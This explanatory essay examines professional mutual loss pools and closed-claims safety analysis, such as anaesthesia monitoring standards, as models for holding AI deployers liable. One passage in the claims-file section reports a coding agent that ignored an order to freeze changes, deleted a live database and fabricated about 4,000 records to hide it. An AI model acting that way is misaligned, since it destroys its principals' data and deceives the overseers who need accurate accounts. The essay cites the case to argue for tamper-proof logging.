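# Professional mutual loss pools as a model for holding AI deployers accountable

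## How professional loss pools work and what AI deployers can be liable for

In a mutual loss pool, members of a trade or profession pay into a common fund that covers their liabilities, and they or their professional body own or control the fund. American lawyers and doctors set up many of their present pools in the 1970s and 1980s, and some have grown very large. *Mutually Assured Protection Among Large U.S. Law Firms* (Baker and Swedloff, 2017) gives a very rough estimate that lawyers-only pools cover more than 40 percent of the lawyers in US firms with over fifty lawyers.

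Organisations that use AI systems in their own work, such as hospitals, banks, employers and law firms, have begun to owe money for what those systems do. Some of the conditions that pushed professionals into pools also apply to these AI deployers. In *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, Andrews reported from industry interviews that insurers are wary of them and have little claims history to use in setting prices. Whether a pool would suit these deployers depends on what it does with its members' money.

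### Insurance from the ground up

A liability insurer charges the policyholder a premium and in return covers claims, which are demands for compensation from people who say the policyholder harmed them. The insurer normally investigates each claim, arranges the defence, and pays any settlement or judgment.

Medical malpractice policies generally have two payment limits, one for each claim and one for all claims in the policy period (usually a year), according to *Obstetrical Malpractice Insurance*, from the National Academies Press. If a doctor with a $200,000/$600,000 policy loses a $500,000 case, the insurer pays $200,000 and the doctor owes the other $300,000. The patient doesn't receive whatever part of that the doctor can't pay.

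The retention, or deductible, is the first part of a loss, which the policyholder pays alone. If a law firm with a $1 million retention settles a claim for $6 million, the firm pays the first $1 million and the insurer pays the other $5 million. A broker told Baker and Swedloff (2015, *Liability Insurer Data as a Window on Lawyers' Professional Liability*) that large firms tend to carry big retentions and want freedom in how they defend themselves, while insurers get much more involved in claims against small firms with small retentions.

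A patient may sue years after an operation, which complicates insurance. An occurrence policy covers incidents that happen while it is in force, whenever the claim arrives. A claims-made policy covers claims filed while it is in force, so the insurer doesn't have to forecast claims far into the future. Even then, months or years can pass between a claim and its payment, and the insurer sets aside an estimated amount, called a reserve, to cover it. If the estimate is too low, the insurer appears financially stronger than it is until it has to pay the claims.

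Insurers also buy reinsurance, under which another company takes over part of their losses for a share of the premium. Some pools can also make a supplementary call, which is a demand for extra payment from members when the fund falls short. A member of such a pool may get a second bill for a past year, whereas a customer of an ordinary insurance company owes nothing beyond the premium. Pools without this power recover the money more slowly, by charging more in later years.

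### Who owns the fund and who pays when it runs short

A commercial insurer belongs to outside shareholders. They supply the capital, keep the profit and absorb the loss when claims exceed premiums. Their managers decide whom to insure and on what conditions, and the shareholders can leave if the business becomes unprofitable. In a pool, the policyholders take the shareholders' role. They receive any surplus as dividends or lower charges, and they cover losses from capital they have already contributed or through future charges. Committees of members, or directors appointed by the professional body, set the rules.

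Professionals seem to care a good deal that they own the pool. Speaking of the demands a pool makes on its members, one law firm's general counsel told Baker and Swedloff, "we own it, and we direct it to do so." Lawyers who would resent an insurance company telling them how to run their practice will accept much the same instruction from their peers.

A pool starts at a disadvantage in spreading risk, though. Shareholders' money comes from the whole capital market, while a pool's own money comes from people in the same line of work, who may well all have a bad year at the same time. The National Academies chapter calls doctor-owned insurers "inferior bearers of risk" because they are small and undiversified. Regulators and rating agencies had the same worry and pressed such insurers to expand into other states and other kinds of business, according to *Influences of Organizational Form on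 Medical Malpractice Insurer Operations* (Lei and Schmit, 2008).

Pools usually make up for their weaker capital by buying reinsurance. All the lawyers' pools that Baker and Swedloff studied buy it from commercial companies or from the Lloyd's of London market, so a law firm is really choosing between a commercial policy and a hybrid of pool and commercial cover. The pool's advantage is its members' incentives. The economist Patricia Danzon, whose work the National Academies chapter relies on here, argued that policyholders who keep the profits and bear the losses, as pool members do, have stronger incentives to study their claims and manage their risks, and that they also know more about the work.

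The argument is plausible, but the direct evidence is limited. Baker and Swedloff interviewed 53 people, found through referrals from one market insider to the next. Such interviews can show how pools operate and why firms join them, but not whether member firms commit less malpractice. Commercial insurers and brokers said they now offer similar loss prevention (advice, training and inspection meant to reduce claims), often at a lower price. Baker and Swedloff still thought the pools were more committed to it, and that competition from the pools had led commercial insurers to improve.

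### Three kinds of pool, one crisis

The main American pools arose because commercial insurers steeply raised malpractice premiums or stopped selling the cover in the mid-1970s. Claims had become more frequent and more expensive while the cost of capital was rising, and many states refused the rate increases, or the switch to claims-made policies, that insurers said they needed. Premiums rose to three, four and even five times their earlier level, according to *CA Insurer Notes Fewer Claims, Lower Premiums* (Sabella, 1987), which was written on behalf of one of the resulting doctor-owned companies.

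Doctors in Arizona founded such a company after the state's main malpractice insurer declared the risk "uninsurable" in 1975 and announced that it would stop writing policies there on 31 March 1976. Led by Jack Brooks, they first tried and failed to keep the insurer, then drafted emergency legislation that let them open a mutual company, MICA, without the minimum capital the state normally required, according to the company's history, *Where It All Began*. The Arizona Medical Association backed a loan. Each new policyholder bought a "surplus note", in effect an interest-bearing loan to the company, and a state-created plan reinsured every policy. The first policies had limits of $100,000 per claim and $300,000 in total, with a further $1 million of cover from the state plan. MICA had repaid all the notes by 1983 and paid its first dividend in 1988.

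Commercial rivals called these companies "bedpan mutuals", and the name stuck. By 1987 there were about forty, and they insured more than half of all practising physicians in the country. A MICA policy also let the doctor refuse a settlement, when most insurers kept that decision for themselves.

Oregon's lawyers went further and made their pool compulsory. Beitiks's *In Oregon, you just ante up* describes how the state bar, faced with high prices and scarce cover, put a plan to its members at an annual meeting and then got the legislature to pass it. The Oregon Revised Statutes' section on the *Duties and authority of bar and of board of governors* (2025) allows the bar to require lawyers in private practice to carry insurance. The bar may also run the fund that provides the insurance, charge lawyers for it and define what it covers. The Professional Liability Fund opened on 1 July 1978.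 According to the Oregon State Bar Professional Liability Fund's *Who We Are*, it now covers about half of the roughly 14,000 bar licensees who live in the state, for up to $300,000 per claim and in total, at a basic charge of $3,500 each in 2026. The bar's governors pick the fund's nine directors, two of whom must not be bar licensees.

Lawyers in private practice in Oregon must get this basic layer of coverage from the fund, and the fund can't turn away a lawyer it considers careless, so all members share the cost of one another's claims. The board raised the charge back to $3,500 for 2024, the first increase in 13 years, because of inflation and other financial pressures, according to the fund's *2023 Annual Report*. No other US state has copied the model. Kirk Hall, then the fund's chief executive, told Beitiks that other state bars would call enthusiastically, then call back three months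 later to say it wouldn't work for them. He also said that every Canadian province and Australian state had a compulsory scheme, so the obstacle may be specific to the United States.

### ALAS, the pool that chooses its members

The Attorneys' Liability Assurance Society (ALAS) is the largest lawyer-owned mutual in the United States and works on the opposite principle to Oregon's. A group of large law firms founded it in 1979. ALAS's *Our Story* gives the number of firms as 35, with 5,000 lawyers and $1 million in capital, though a former general counsel of the company put it at 31. The firms objected that commercial insurers entered and left the market at will and priced large law firms together with solo lawyers and accountants.

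By October 2026 ALAS insured 224 firms with about 85,000 lawyers, including 95 of the Am Law 200, a ranking of leading US firms. Its net worth was $1.36 billion and it offered limits of up to $100 million per claim, according to ALAS's *Key Attributes of Our Mutual Company* (2026). That limit is unusually high. When Baker and Swedloff wrote in 2015, a commercial insurer typically offered any one law firm no more than $10 million in coverage, so a firm that wanted $50 million needed at least five insurers to share the risk. On a $25 million loss, each of the five would pay $5 million, provided they all agreed that the policy covered it.

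Partners of member firms sit on the ALAS committees that oversee claims, admissions, loss prevention, investments and reinsurance. ALAS charges every firm the same price per lawyer for the same cover and imposes risk management duties in return. It can charge a uniform price partly because it is selective about which firms it admits. A firm needs at least 35 lawyers, and ALAS reviews its past claims, management and approach to risk before admitting it.

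ALAS's early bylaws also barred firms based in New York, and it charged Californian firms more. A senior broker told Baker and Swedloff that this policy came from ALAS's most important reinsurer. If so, a pool's rules can come from its reinsurers as well as its members. The excluded firms built three smaller pools, in New York, San Francisco and the rest of California. ALAS dropped its geographic restrictions in 2000, but by then most of those firms had settled into their own pools.

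ALAS describes its finances in glowing terms, and one rating agency agrees that its capital is very strong. Its 2025 results were weaker. AM Best, another rating agency, found that claims from that year cost ALAS more than it earned from covering them. Reserves from earlier years again turned out larger than necessary, but by much less than before, and the excess did not make up the difference, as Risk & Insurance reported in *Legal Professional Liability Insurers Post Strong Results Despite Rising Social Inflation Pressures*.

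### Deployers, developers and the companies behind the model

At least three parties may have contributed to a harmful AI output. Suppose a hospital buys a program that drafts discharge letters. The hospital is the deployer, because it uses the system in its own services. The software company that wrote the program is the developer. If the program runs on a general-purpose language model from a third company, that company is the foundation model provider, and its model probably underlies thousands of other products. If a letter gives the wrong dose, the patient will usually know only that the hospital was involved.

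Courts and regulators have so far generally treated AI as a tool and held the organisation that uses it responsible for the output, according to a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that Risk & Insurance summarised in *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). Deployers are not generally subject to strict liability, meaning liability without fault. They become liable by failing to take reasonable care, misleading people, or breaching a regulation.

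The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but another page of the site contradicted this. Moffatt bought the tickets, flew, and applied, and the airline refused. To win, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was wrong, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that the reliance cost money. Air Canada argued that it could not be held liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission",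 held that the chatbot was simply part of the website, and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02.

Small claims decisions do not bind other courts, and Air Canada defended the case badly. It offered no information about the nature of its chatbot and didn't produce the contract terms it relied on. Still, Air Canada lost because it had not taken reasonable care over the chatbot's accuracy, so a deployer with records of testing and correction might win.

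Discrimination claims can cost deployers more. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle with Massachusetts, according to the state Attorney General's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). Earnest had used AI models to decide who could borrow, on what terms and at what price. The Attorney General alleged that it had failed to mitigate the risk that these models would disadvantage Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. The settlement also required Earnest to set up a detailed governance structure for its models, according to DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025). Because the settlement covered other alleged consumer protection violations too, the AI models account for only part of the payment.

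An earlier settlement by the tutoring company iTutorGroup is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The company agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 to rejected applicants aged 40 and over, as Bloomberg Government reported in *EEOC Settles First-of-Its-Kind AI Bias in Hiring Lawsuit* (2023). The EEOC alleged that the company had programmed its software to reject older applicants. An employer that does this is in much the same position as one that writes an unlawful rule in a memo. The case is harder when a model has picked up a bias that nobody chose.

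That case is now before a federal court in San Francisco, with the vendor as the defendant. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through companies that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. The court has let applicants sue Workday as an agent of the employers, on claims of discrimination by age, race, sex and disability. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) explains that, under the court's rulings, Workday may have to answer for what its own AI does, but not for screening on criteria that an employer selected. No one has proved any discrimination yet, and the court will hear the request for a full class action on 9 March 2027.

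A Munich court went further in a ruling against Google on 9 June 2026. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had linked two local publishers to scams, which the cited sources didn't support. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements and rejected the defence that users know AI can err (Heaton, 2026, *You can't blame the AI*). Google said it planned to appeal. The ruling doesn't shift liability from deployers to developers, because Google both built the system and offered it to the public under its own name. An ordinary deployer that did only the second would be just as liable.

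How much a deployer can recover from its supplier depends on their contract, and standard terms favor the supplier. Gallagher Re found that these terms cap liability at 12 months of fees and give no warranty of performance. A lender that pays $300,000 a year for a model and then owes $2.5 million because of it could recover at most $300,000 under such terms. The cap does not bind a job applicant who never signed the contract, which is one reason the Workday case matters to vendors. Deployers' own insurance may not cover the remaining loss either, because it is often unclear which existing policy covers an AI error, and some insurers have started to exclude such losses.

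### Three tests for a pool

A pool is worth including in an accountability scheme if it compensates the people its members injure, changes how members practise, and stays solvent through a bad year, though these goals can conflict.

Compensation depends on who has cover, for how much, and for what. Oregon does well on who is covered, since all its private practitioners have cover unless they qualify for an exemption, whereas Baker and Swedloff's 2015 article cites an estimate that at least half of American solo and small-firm lawyers have none. It does less well on the amount, because $300,000 would cover only a small part of a serious loss. Oregon's fund pays "money damages" for errors in professional services. A deployers' pool with the same wording would probably not have paid for Earnest's settlement with a state. Moffatt's C$812 would have been below almost any retention, the part of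 a loss that a member pays itself, so Air Canada would have needed a pool only if thousands of passengers had received the same wrong answer.

It is harder to show that a pool changed its members' practice than to show that it paid claims. MICA suggests that doctors' involvement may have helped to reduce claims by the early 1980s, but claims rose sharply again a few years later with the same doctors in charge. The National Academies chapter, which looked at studies available in 1988, found too little data to judge whether insurers' risk management efforts worked. Selective entry makes the effect even harder to measure. ALAS admits firms with good records, so we would expect its members to have good records even if its advice did nothing. Selective entry also puts the tests in conflict, because turning away careless applicants protects the fund but leaves their victims with only what the applicants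 can pay.

In a bad year, ALAS's net worth could pay for thirteen claims at the full $100 million limit before any reinsurance. That is a comfortable margin for law firms, since Baker and Swedloff found only 28 publicly known malpractice verdicts and settlements of $35 million or more, spread over many years and many insurers. AI deployers have no comparable claims record, and many of them use the same few models. Gallagher Re warned that a critical flaw in one of these models could trigger claims against thousands of unrelated policyholders at the same time.

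## How claims records are turned into safety rules

An insurer that pays for a professional's mistake keeps a detailed file on the claim. The file closes when the parties settle or drop the claim, or a court decides it, and researchers can then trace the case from the first error to the final cost. Closed-claims analysis is the study of many such files together. Reviewers code each file by injury, cause and preventability, and look for recurring causes. The profession then writes rules to address those causes, and later files show whether such claims have become rarer.

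Anaesthesia is the usual example. In the early 1980s, anaesthesiologists made up 3 percent of insured doctors in the United States but accounted for 11 percent of the money paid for patient injuries (Cheney, 1999, *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project*). The American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) started the Closed Claims Project in 1984, hoping that fewer injuries would lead to fewer claims and lower premiums. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends the project as a model for AI insurers and says that the resulting practices "helped drive a sharp reduction in fatalities", though the evidence supports a weaker version of that claim.

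### Reading and coding the files

Serious injuries under anaesthesia are so rare that a single hospital may go years without one. Insurers had already gathered cases from many hospitals, so their files were a cheap way to study these injuries. A typical file contains the hospital and anaesthesia records, statements from the staff, expert reviews, summaries of sworn testimony, and the cost of the settlement or award. By 1999 the project had files from 35 insurers, and the insurers then taking part covered about 14,500 of the country's roughly 23,000 practising anaesthesiologists.

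Practising anaesthesiologists read the files at the insurers' offices and complete a standard form for each claim. The form covers the patient, the procedure, the sequence of events, the injury and its severity, the quality of care and the payment (Metzner, Posner and colleagues, 2011, *Closed claims' analysis*). Reviewers include claims that ended without payment, but leave out dental injuries and any case whose events they can't reconstruct. One of the project's investigators then checks the judgements about cause and care. Disputed cases go to a second investigator and, if necessary, to a discussion among three. The entries are anonymous, so nobody can trace them to a doctor or an insurer.

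Judging preventability is the weakest step. Cheney wrote that the reliability of the reviews fell within the accepted range, but Metzner and colleagues list poor agreement between reviewers among the method's limitations. The APSF Newsletter's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies* helps explain the difference. Pairs of reviewers agreed fairly well overall about whether care had been appropriate, but only slightly when the injury was temporary. They also tended to judge care more harshly when the injury was permanent. A pool could reduce this bias by hiding the outcome from reviewers until they had assessed the conduct. Reviewers also agreed poorly about whether a given monitor would have prevented the complication, a judgement on which safety rules often depend.

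Even so, a few claims can reveal a pattern that no single hospital would notice. Among the project's first 900 claims were 14 young, healthy patients whose hearts had suddenly stopped under spinal anaesthesia. The staff had responded appropriately each time, yet six patients died and the other eight suffered permanent brain damage. The researchers suspected that chest compressions don't drive enough blood to the brain when a spinal anaesthetic has blocked the nerves that regulate circulation. They recommended giving adrenaline early, and later reports from other doctors supported early drug treatment.

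The 14 files were enough to suggest this explanation but not to test it. Claims come with no comparison group, and the insurers didn't know how many anaesthetics their doctors had given, so the project can't calculate how risky any procedure is. The records also omit injured patients who never claim and include some people who claim without any apparent injury.

### Harvard's rules and its insurer

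When Harvard's teaching hospitals developed safety rules, they started from their own malpractice losses. Their insurer, CRICO, is a pool because the Harvard medical community both owns it and is insured by it. Anaesthesiologists were 3 percent of the faculty at the nine hospitals but accounted for over 12 percent of malpractice payouts, as Eichhorn (2020) recalls in *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety*.

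CRICO asked whether these accidents were preventable, and a committee of anaesthesiologists reviewed past claims and incidents. The committee concluded that closer monitoring would prevent many of the accidents, according to *Standards for Patient Monitoring During Anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues, 1987). The rules that followed in 1985 were fairly basic. An anaesthetist had to stay in the room throughout, measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and monitor breathing and circulation continuously by one of several listed methods. The rules also required an alarm for disconnected breathing tubes and an oxygen analyser on every machine.

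CRICO raised the question, supplied the loss data and later reduced the price of its insurance. Its vice president for risk management wrote that the standards drew partly on 13 years of losses (Holzer, 1989, *Risk Manager Notes Improvement in Anesthesia Losses*). The doctors wrote the rules themselves. Cooper, in *CRICO's Patient Safety Leadership*, mostly credits the heads of the anaesthesia departments, who were willing to act on the figures. That probably helps explain why the rules met so little resistance.

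In October 1986, the ASA based its national standards on Harvard's rules. Both groups chose the word "standards" over "guidelines". A doctor who wilfully ignored a published standard and injured a patient would almost certainly lose the lawsuit, so doctors had reason to comply even where no insurer checked.

The first national version only encouraged the use of pulse oximeters, clip-on sensors that measure oxygen in the blood, because not every hospital had them yet. The ASA made them compulsory in 1989. By then it had evidence from the Closed Claims Project. In *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps*, Tinker, Dull and colleagues (1989) studied 1,175 claims, and their reviewers judged which ones better monitoring would have prevented. The preventable claims cost 11 times as much as the others. The reviewers thought that a pulse oximeter together with a capnometer,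 which measures carbon dioxide in the breath, could have prevented 93 percent of these preventable claims. Cheney says the ASA might have required the devices anyway, but that no other substantial national evidence existed at the time.

### Ten accidents before, one after

Eichhorn later counted the accidents reported to Harvard's insurer between 1976 and 1988. Among about 1,001,000 patients who were healthy or only mildly ill, there were 11 major accidents caused solely by anaesthesia. Eight were preventable failures to ventilate the patient or deliver enough oxygen. Ten of the 11 happened before the standards took effect in mid-1985 and one afterwards. The difference was not statistically significant, as Islam and Auerbach point out in *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*, a chapter of a US government evidence review.

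About a quarter of the study period came after the standards, so about a quarter of the patients probably did too. If the accident rate had not changed, we would expect two or three of the 11 accidents to have happened after the standards. Even with no change in the rate, there would be about a one in five chance of seeing one or none in that period.

The result also depends heavily on how one accident is classified. *Anesthesiologists' Malpractice Premiums Declining* (Pierce, 1989) reported no major accidents in some 280,000 anaesthetics at CRICO-insured hospitals since August 1985. If there were no accidents after the standards were introduced, the probability of getting a result that good by chance falls to about one in twenty. Eichhorn's later review added more patients and found a more than fivefold reduction. This is stronger evidence, though Eichhorn had also chaired the committee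 that wrote the rules.

Researchers randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to have pulse oximetry or not, and found no difference in deaths or complications. But the trial was far too small to detect the benefit that Harvard was hoping for. At Harvard's rate of 11 accidents per million patients, a group that size would suffer about 0.2 accidents.

Eichhorn's preferred evidence is the price of insurance, which actuaries base on expected losses. Harvard anaesthesiologists' premiums fell by 66 percent between 1986 and 1991. Some of the reduction had nothing to do with anaesthesia, though. Holzer explains in a letter that the widely quoted 33 percent cut in 1989 included a discount for every Harvard specialty.

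A better measure is the premium for anaesthesiologists as a multiple of the premium for the lowest-risk doctors. This multiple fell from 5.0 to 3.0 at CRICO, and from 5.0 to 3.5 at both St. Paul, a large commercial insurer, and Massachusetts's other main malpractice insurer. That last insurer received 27 major claims for oxygen deprivation in the 18 months to December 1986 and none in 1988.

The improvement went well beyond Harvard, and some of it seems to have come before the national rules. In December 1986, only two months after the ASA adopted its standards, St. Paul published data pointing to fewer mishaps, according to the APSF Newsletter's *Good News and Bad News on Safety* (1987). Pulse oximeters were spreading at the same time. Pierce gave the standards and devices much of the credit, but also listed better training, better-qualified practitioners and better-organised departments.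 Other doctors pointed to safer drugs.

The most persuasive evidence for monitoring is Cheney's finding that claims for the problems a monitor could catch had declined, while claims for difficult intubation had stayed roughly constant. Capnometers can show that a breathing tube has gone into the oesophagus instead of the windpipe, and oximeters that a patient is short of oxygen, but neither does much for a patient whose windpipe is hard to reach. Better training alone would probably have reduced both kinds of claim.

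Deaths and brain damage also fell as a share of all claims, from 56 percent in the 1970s to 31 percent in the early 1990s, though a rise in minor claims could account for part of the fall.

Better monitoring probably saved lives, and claims files helped the profession see where it was needed. It is much less clear how much the written standards added, since the devices were already spreading.

The method's success also made it harder to use, because there were fewer new claims to study. In a letter to the same newsletter, *Far Fewer Closed Claims Available; Director of Study Calls for Help*, Cheney complained that some insurers no longer had enough new anaesthesia claims to justify a reviewer's visit. Even a large insurer may see few. The Doctors Company's *Anesthesiology Closed Claims Study* found about eighty a year at that doctor-owned insurer between 2007 and 2018, excluding claims involving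 tooth damage or pain medicine. A pool will often need files from other pools to find rare causes.

### Thirty years of lawyers' claims

Lawyers' claims show no comparable turning point. Baker and Swedloff examined American Bar Association studies of insurers that mainly cover small firms, along with annual reports from ALAS, the large firms' pool. In both groups, the mix of claims by practice area barely changed in thirty years. But at ALAS firms, the number of "real claims" per thousand lawyers fell from a peak in the 1990s, and the average loss per claim, adjusted for inflation, also fell. Real claims are all claims except those initially classified as without merit.

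The stable mix of claims suggests that no large area of legal work found a remedy as effective as the capnometer while the other areas failed to improve. Lawyers may still have learned something, because each area's share would stay the same if claims fell by a third in every area. The mix could also hide changes in what causes claims within an area. A missed deadline and a conflict of interest can both lead to a litigation claim, and one could become rarer while the other became more common.

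The claims rate at ALAS fell, as we would expect if its loss prevention worked, but there are other explanations. A comparison that starts from a peak will usually show a decline. ALAS chooses its members, its membership changed over the period, and there is no matched group of firms outside the pool to compare it with. If member firms grew mainly by hiring junior lawyers, who may attract fewer claims each, the rate could fall without anyone becoming more careful.

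Unlike the anaesthesiologists' project, ALAS could calculate a rate of claims because it knew how many lawyers it insured. A pool of AI deployers could go further and require members to report how many letters, loan decisions or customer conversations their systems handled. Without such figures, a rise in claims might only mean that members were using AI more.

The lawyers' data also suggest which claims are worth studying. At ALAS, litigation produced about 40 percent of claims, but work on corporate transactions produced most of the dollar losses. A pool that wrote its rules about the most frequent claims would miss the most expensive ones. In the small-firm studies, 64 to 70 percent of claims involved less than $1,000 in expenses, so their files probably contain little investigation to learn from.

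### What an AI claims file would have to hold

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) say in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that closed claims histories don't yet exist for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. They argue that an insurer can learn little from the model's name alone. The same command to delete files may be harmless in a test environment but ruinous in a bank's live records. They therefore propose a record that links the customer, the task, the log of the agent's actions, the assets at risk and the loss the contract covers.

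When an AI-written hospital discharge letter gives the wrong dose, the model may have misread a correct record, the software may have given it an old prescription list, or the hospital's instructions may have been ambiguous. The doctor who was supposed to check the letter may also have had forty others to approve in ten minutes. These causes call for different rules, and a file that contains only the letter and the patient's injury doesn't show which of them led to the error.

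| In an anaesthesia file | In an AI claims file | What a reviewer could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment in use | Model version, settings, and the tools and data it could reach | Whether other members are exposed to the same fault |
| Anaesthesia record | Timed log of instructions, inputs, outputs and tool use | Where the error entered |
| Statements from staff | Who reviewed the output, what they saw and how long they had | Whether the human check was a real one |
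| Expert review | Repeat runs of the case with one condition changed | Whether a proposed rule would have helped |
| Injury and payment | People affected, money lost and who paid | Whether the cause justifies a rule |

The log has to come from somewhere the AI system can't alter. Trout and colleagues describe a coding agent made by Replit that had been told to freeze all changes. It deleted a live database, then generated about 4,000 fake records that concealed the deletion. An investigator who relied on the agent's account, or on the database as the agent left it, could easily have recorded the wrong cause.

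Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. By then it may be too late to collect the evidence, so a pool would do better to make logging a condition of membership. It would also need to require all members to use the same categories, so that its reviewers don't have to translate between members' systems.

Reviewers of AI incidents could test whether a safeguard would have helped, whereas Tinker's anaesthesia reviewers had to imagine whether a monitor would have saved a patient. A reviewer of the discharge letter could run the same case a hundred times with an automatic dose check and a hundred times without it, because a model can give different answers to the same input. The test would require the original model version, which its provider may withdraw, so the pool should run the test soon after the incident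 rather than wait years for the claim to close.

### How quickly the lessons go out of date

An anaesthesia injury usually took about five years to enter the closed claims database. Checking a rule takes even longer. The ASA issued guidelines on difficult airways in 1993, partly because of claims data. In 1999, Cheney was still waiting for enough newer claims to assess the guidelines. *Management of the Difficult Airway*, by Peterson, Domino and colleagues, later did so using 179 claims from before and after the guidelines.

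AI systems change much faster than that. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months (an eightfold increase each year), and that new uses and vulnerabilities appear on a similar timescale. Developers now tend to replace their leading models within months, so after five years a claims file would usually describe a model that hardly any member still used.

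Some AI claims will close sooner. Jake Moffatt's small claim against Air Canada arose from a dispute that began in November 2022 and was decided in 2024. Even so, the airline had more than a year to replace its chatbot before the decision. The large claims that threaten a pool's finances are likely to take longer.

How long a claims file stays useful depends on the kind of lesson it contains. Claims involving anaesthetic gas equipment once pointed to specific faults, such as breathing circuits that disconnected. Manufacturers improved the designs and hospitals retired older machines. Metzner and colleagues found that anaesthetic gas equipment accounted for only 1 percent of claims from 1990 to 2007. A file about the older machines is now mostly of historical interest.

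Lessons about conduct lasted longer. Eichhorn stresses that the real aim of the 1986 standards was continuous attention to the patient, and that the devices were a means to it. That rule was still right when the same problem later reappeared, but staff had to apply it in new settings. Claims involving sedation under an anaesthetist's supervision, without full general anaesthesia, rose from 2 percent of the total in the 1980s to 10 percent after 2000. Many of the newer oxygen-deprivation cases involved too much sedation and too little monitoring of the patient's breathing, sometimes outside the operating room.

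An AI pool should expect advice about a particular model's errors to expire quickly, and advice about how members use models to last longer. Advice against giving an agent permission to delete the only copy of a database will probably remain good through many changes of model. Rules about human review are less certain to last. A doctor who finds a mistake in one letter in ten has a reason to keep reading carefully. If a better model makes a mistake in only one letter in ten thousand, the doctor may stop looking, and the review rule will then protect patients less.

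### Can near misses and tests replace claims?

A pool may not need to wait for lawsuits. Trout and colleagues propose combining claims with reports of incidents and near misses. They would also use performance test results in place of missing loss data, including when setting premiums.

Anaesthesia offers a good precedent for collecting incident reports directly. The Closed Claims Project's files on children often did not show why a child's heart had stopped. In 1994 the project helped to set up a registry to which hospitals reported such cases. By 1999 the registry had nearly 300 cases from 63 institutions. Unlike the claims files, it also had the total number of anaesthetics from which its cases came, more than a million, which gave a rate of 2.7 cardiac arrests per 10,000 anaesthetics.

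Those were actual cardiac arrests, however, and near misses are harder to interpret. In the large trial of pulse oximetry, staff detected more episodes of low oxygen in the monitored patients, but those patients did no better. Even this trial was too small to rule out a benefit in rare accidents, but it shows that detecting more warning signs does not necessarily prevent more injuries. The volume of warnings is another problem. Islam and Auerbach cite a study of intensive care units in which an alarm sounded every 37 minutes, and 72 percent of alarms led to no change in treatment. A pool that collected every odd output from every member's chatbot would face the same problem on a much larger scale.

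Test results arrive fastest, but their connection to losses is still weak. Xu and colleagues scored 5,000 recorded runs by coding agents, using features such as whether an action could be undone. The score ranked a riskier run above a safer one about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They also asked experts to check 300 of their estimates of what agents' actions would cost, and the experts accepted 295. This suggests the estimates are reasonable, but only paid claims could confirm them.

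One clear advantage of tests is that they can find harm that nobody reports. A rejected loan applicant usually cannot tell that a model treated similar people differently. A lender can find out by comparing the model's decisions across groups, possibly years before any claim arrives.

A pool would do well to write provisional rules from incidents and tests, then use closed claims to check whether those rules address the losses its members pay for. Harvard's committee took a similar approach. It studied incidents as well as claims and issued its standards in 1985, when the ASA's national database was just starting.

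## How pools make members follow the rules

A rule drawn from past claims prevents losses only if members follow it. Harvard's anaesthetists had written their own monitoring standards and knew that a breach would count against them in court, so they needed little pressure to comply. Few pools can rely on members to comply so readily. *Regulation by Liability Insurance* (Baker and Swedloff, 2013) lists seven ways liability insurers can influence the people they insure: pricing by risk, choosing whom to cover, writing exclusions into the contract, managing claims, advising on loss prevention, supporting research and education, and dealing with public regulators. Apart from price, the pressure on a member ranges from advice it can ignore to the loss of its cover.

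### From advice to expulsion

Advice is the mildest form of pressure. ALAS, the pool for large law firms, employs former law firm partners whom members can call about a difficult conflict of interest. Professional bodies offer simpler help. On 15 June, the Law Society of Newfoundland and Labrador (2026) posted a tip, which lawyers can skip without penalty, on how they might respond to clients who arrive with AI-generated documents or strategies.

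Large firms often want such advice, however, for several reasons that Swedloff gives in Temple Law School's *How Law Firms Purchase Malpractice Insurance*. The firm pays its retention on every loss, and a lawsuit can damage its reputation even when the insurer pays the rest. Partners may have much of their own wealth in the firm. They also want to know what rival firms do and worry about being different. A hospital that used AI would probably want advice for much the same reasons. A company that screens tenants for landlords has less to fear, because the people it turns down seldom learn why.

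Compulsory training is a stronger measure, since a pool can check who has completed it. Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Ramps Up AI Training to Combat Breach Threats, Misuses* (2026) reports a survey in which about 70 percent of the law firms that answered questions on technology training offered a course on generative AI, and some required one. At firms that offered a course, about 73 percent of lawyers on average had completed it. A pool could press the rest to attend, though completing a course doesn't show that anyone works differently afterwards.

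Every ALAS firm also names a loss prevention partner, who passes the pool's guidance on to colleagues. The pool then has a contact at each firm, and one senior lawyer there has a reason to pay attention. A general counsel interviewed for Baker and Swedloff's 2017 article in the *Connecticut Insurance Law Journal* compared the effect of pool meetings to that of a board of directors. In this lawyer's view, managers who regularly have to explain their decisions to a board make better ones, even if the board never has a great idea.

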